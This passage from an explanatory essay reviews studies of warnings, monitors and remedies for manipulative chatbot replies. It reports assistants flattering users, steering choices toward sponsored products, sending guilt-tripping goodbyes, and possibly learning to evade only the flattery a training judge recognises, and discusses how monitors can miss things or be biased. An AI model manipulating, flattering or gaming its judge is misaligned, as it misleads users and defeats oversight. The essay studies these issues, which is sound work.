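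These disclosures were also much more reliable than an outsider's would be. The chatbot in the American advice experiment planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the warnings were based on that plan. A classifier that read only the conversation had barely above-chance agreement with human annotators. An assistant's operator knows its instructions and could disclose them accurately, but an operator with something to sell has a reason not to disclose them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

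### What warnings do to good advice

All three of these experiments could have produced much the same results if the warnings just made people distrust everything an assistant wrote. The experiment on harmful advice didn't include an honest chatbot, so we don't know whether the same tags would have put people off sound advice. The British chatbot argued with facts and evidence, so the disclosure may have kept some people from being persuaded by good arguments. In *AI Watchdog*, people with the dismissable warning saw about four false alarms each, and the tasks included choices after ordinary replies. Comparing those choices between the groups would have shown whether the warnings also discouraged people from taking good suggestions, but *AI Watchdog* reports results only for choices the assistant tried to steer.

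*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude ran a browser extension that checked every reply for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and possible false statements. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them to users. In the second, it showed a small label under each reply, which people could click for an explanation. It flagged about 44% of replies that week, mostly for minor problems.

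Almost everyone (44 of 45) said that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour showed less change. After a flagged reply, people asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% in the first week, when they couldn't see the flags, and the difference was not statistically significant. They reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week. The study had no control group, so the decline may reflect what they happened to be using the chatbots for, but the tool may also have made checking seem less necessary.

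People's overall trust in chatbots hardly changed, which is some evidence against the worry that warnings cause general distrust. But many participants became more careful, while one said the tool made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". That comfort is dangerous if the detector misses something. A monitor without a price list would pass the pharmacy assistant's hay fever reply, and a user who saw "No issues detected" underneath might be even less likely to ask about cheaper tablets. The label could instead list what the monitor had checked and add that it hadn't compared prices.

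### Changing the assistant instead

Warnings leave the manipulative reply in place, so the user has to deal with it. Companies can also block or rewrite the reply, change how the assistant behaves, or give it fixed rules.

Blocking or rewriting replies spares users the effort of judging a warning, but it makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. A user can dismiss a false warning but can't read good advice that a filter has withheld. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, a monitor for companion chats called SHIELD reduced inappropriate replies, but the test used artificial prompts and doesn't show whether people made better decisions.

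Rewriting works best when the manipulative part is easy to separate. A second model could delete a guilt trip from a goodbye message and keep the rest. But it could not repair the phone comparison without knowing the missing price. Blocking the meditation app's reply to a cancellation request would not help, because the user would still not know how to cancel.

The evidence is stronger for changing the operator's instructions. In the book experiment, leaving out the instruction to persuade prevented far more steering than labelling the sponsored books did. But better instructions don't always remove a bias, as *Just Ask for a Table* showed for GPT-4o.

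Retraining can change behaviour that comes from the model itself. The Stanford researchers who measured sycophancy reported reducing it by modifying models. Shi and colleagues recommend changing training rewards to penalise empty agreement and favour well-supported disagreement, though they did not test this. The risk with any judge used in training is that the model learns to avoid only the flattery the judge recognises.

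A fixed rule is easier to check. A company could require its assistant to begin its answer with the cancellation steps whenever a user asks how to cancel. It could also have the app show a cancel button then, whatever the model writes. In the audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, none of Flourish's goodbyes was manipulative. A company could apparently keep to a rule against manipulative goodbyes, though the audit doesn't show that a rule was the reason for Flourish's result. Rules help much less with advice, because nobody can write down in advance which facts every comparison of laptops must include.

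Independent audits can reveal patterns that no single user could see. For example, an auditor with 200 goodbyes from PolyBuzz can tell whether a clingy one is typical. Audits don't change replies by themselves, but they give companies a reason to fix the problem if the results are public or a regulator can act on them. An auditor with access to the operator's instructions could also check whether the assistant is pursuing an aim that the company hasn't disclosed.

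For cancellations, a fixed rule seems clearly better than a warning, because it gives users what they asked for and requires no judgement about manipulation. For sales advice, the most direct remedy is to remove the instruction to sell. Warnings are most useful where the company won't make these changes, or where the slant comes from training and the developer hasn't yet found a way to remove it. Users have limited ways to protect themselves. One of Shi and colleagues' participants planned to tell the assistant they didn't want to buy anything, but another thought the only defence against a politically slanted assistant was to stop using it.

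### Does the monitor steer people too?

A critic could call these interventions paternalistic, because some people enjoy flattery and a monitor that keeps interrupting a pleasant conversation imposes its designer's taste on them. This objection is stronger against blocking and retraining, which change what everyone gets, than against a warning that people can switch off. The *Safety Nudges* extension, for example, let users pause it or make it less sensitive.

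Enjoying flattery is also different from wanting to be misled. The participant who liked the inflated intelligence estimate knew it was inflated, so a monitor has little reason to interfere. The one who found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming changed their mind as soon as they saw a more careful answer. Tarsney's standard, based on what people would endorse with the relevant information and time to think, supports respecting the first preference and giving a warning in the second case.

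The more troubling objection, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues raise themselves, is that a monitor can manipulate people too. Their dismissable warning changed people's choices, but people didn't report any greater awareness of dark patterns, and the researchers describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion. The influence wasn't hidden, though. Participants could see the dog, read which suspected pattern it had flagged, and ignore it. But a company with its own products to sell could use the same dog to flag recommendations for its rivals.

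A monitor also has to read the whole conversation. Participants who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the assistant's steering and less likely to report noticing it, so a monitor's records could help a company find the people easiest to influence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that monitors should run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a server. By default, the *Safety Nudges* extension sent ChatGPT conversations to one of Anthropic's models and Claude conversations to one of OpenAI's, which kept each assistant from evaluating its own conversations but sent them to a competitor's model.

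Independent auditors can test a monitor much as they would an assistant. They could give it two versions of a slanted laptop comparison, identical except that the brand names are swapped. If the monitor more often flags the version that favours a competitor of its maker, it is biased too.
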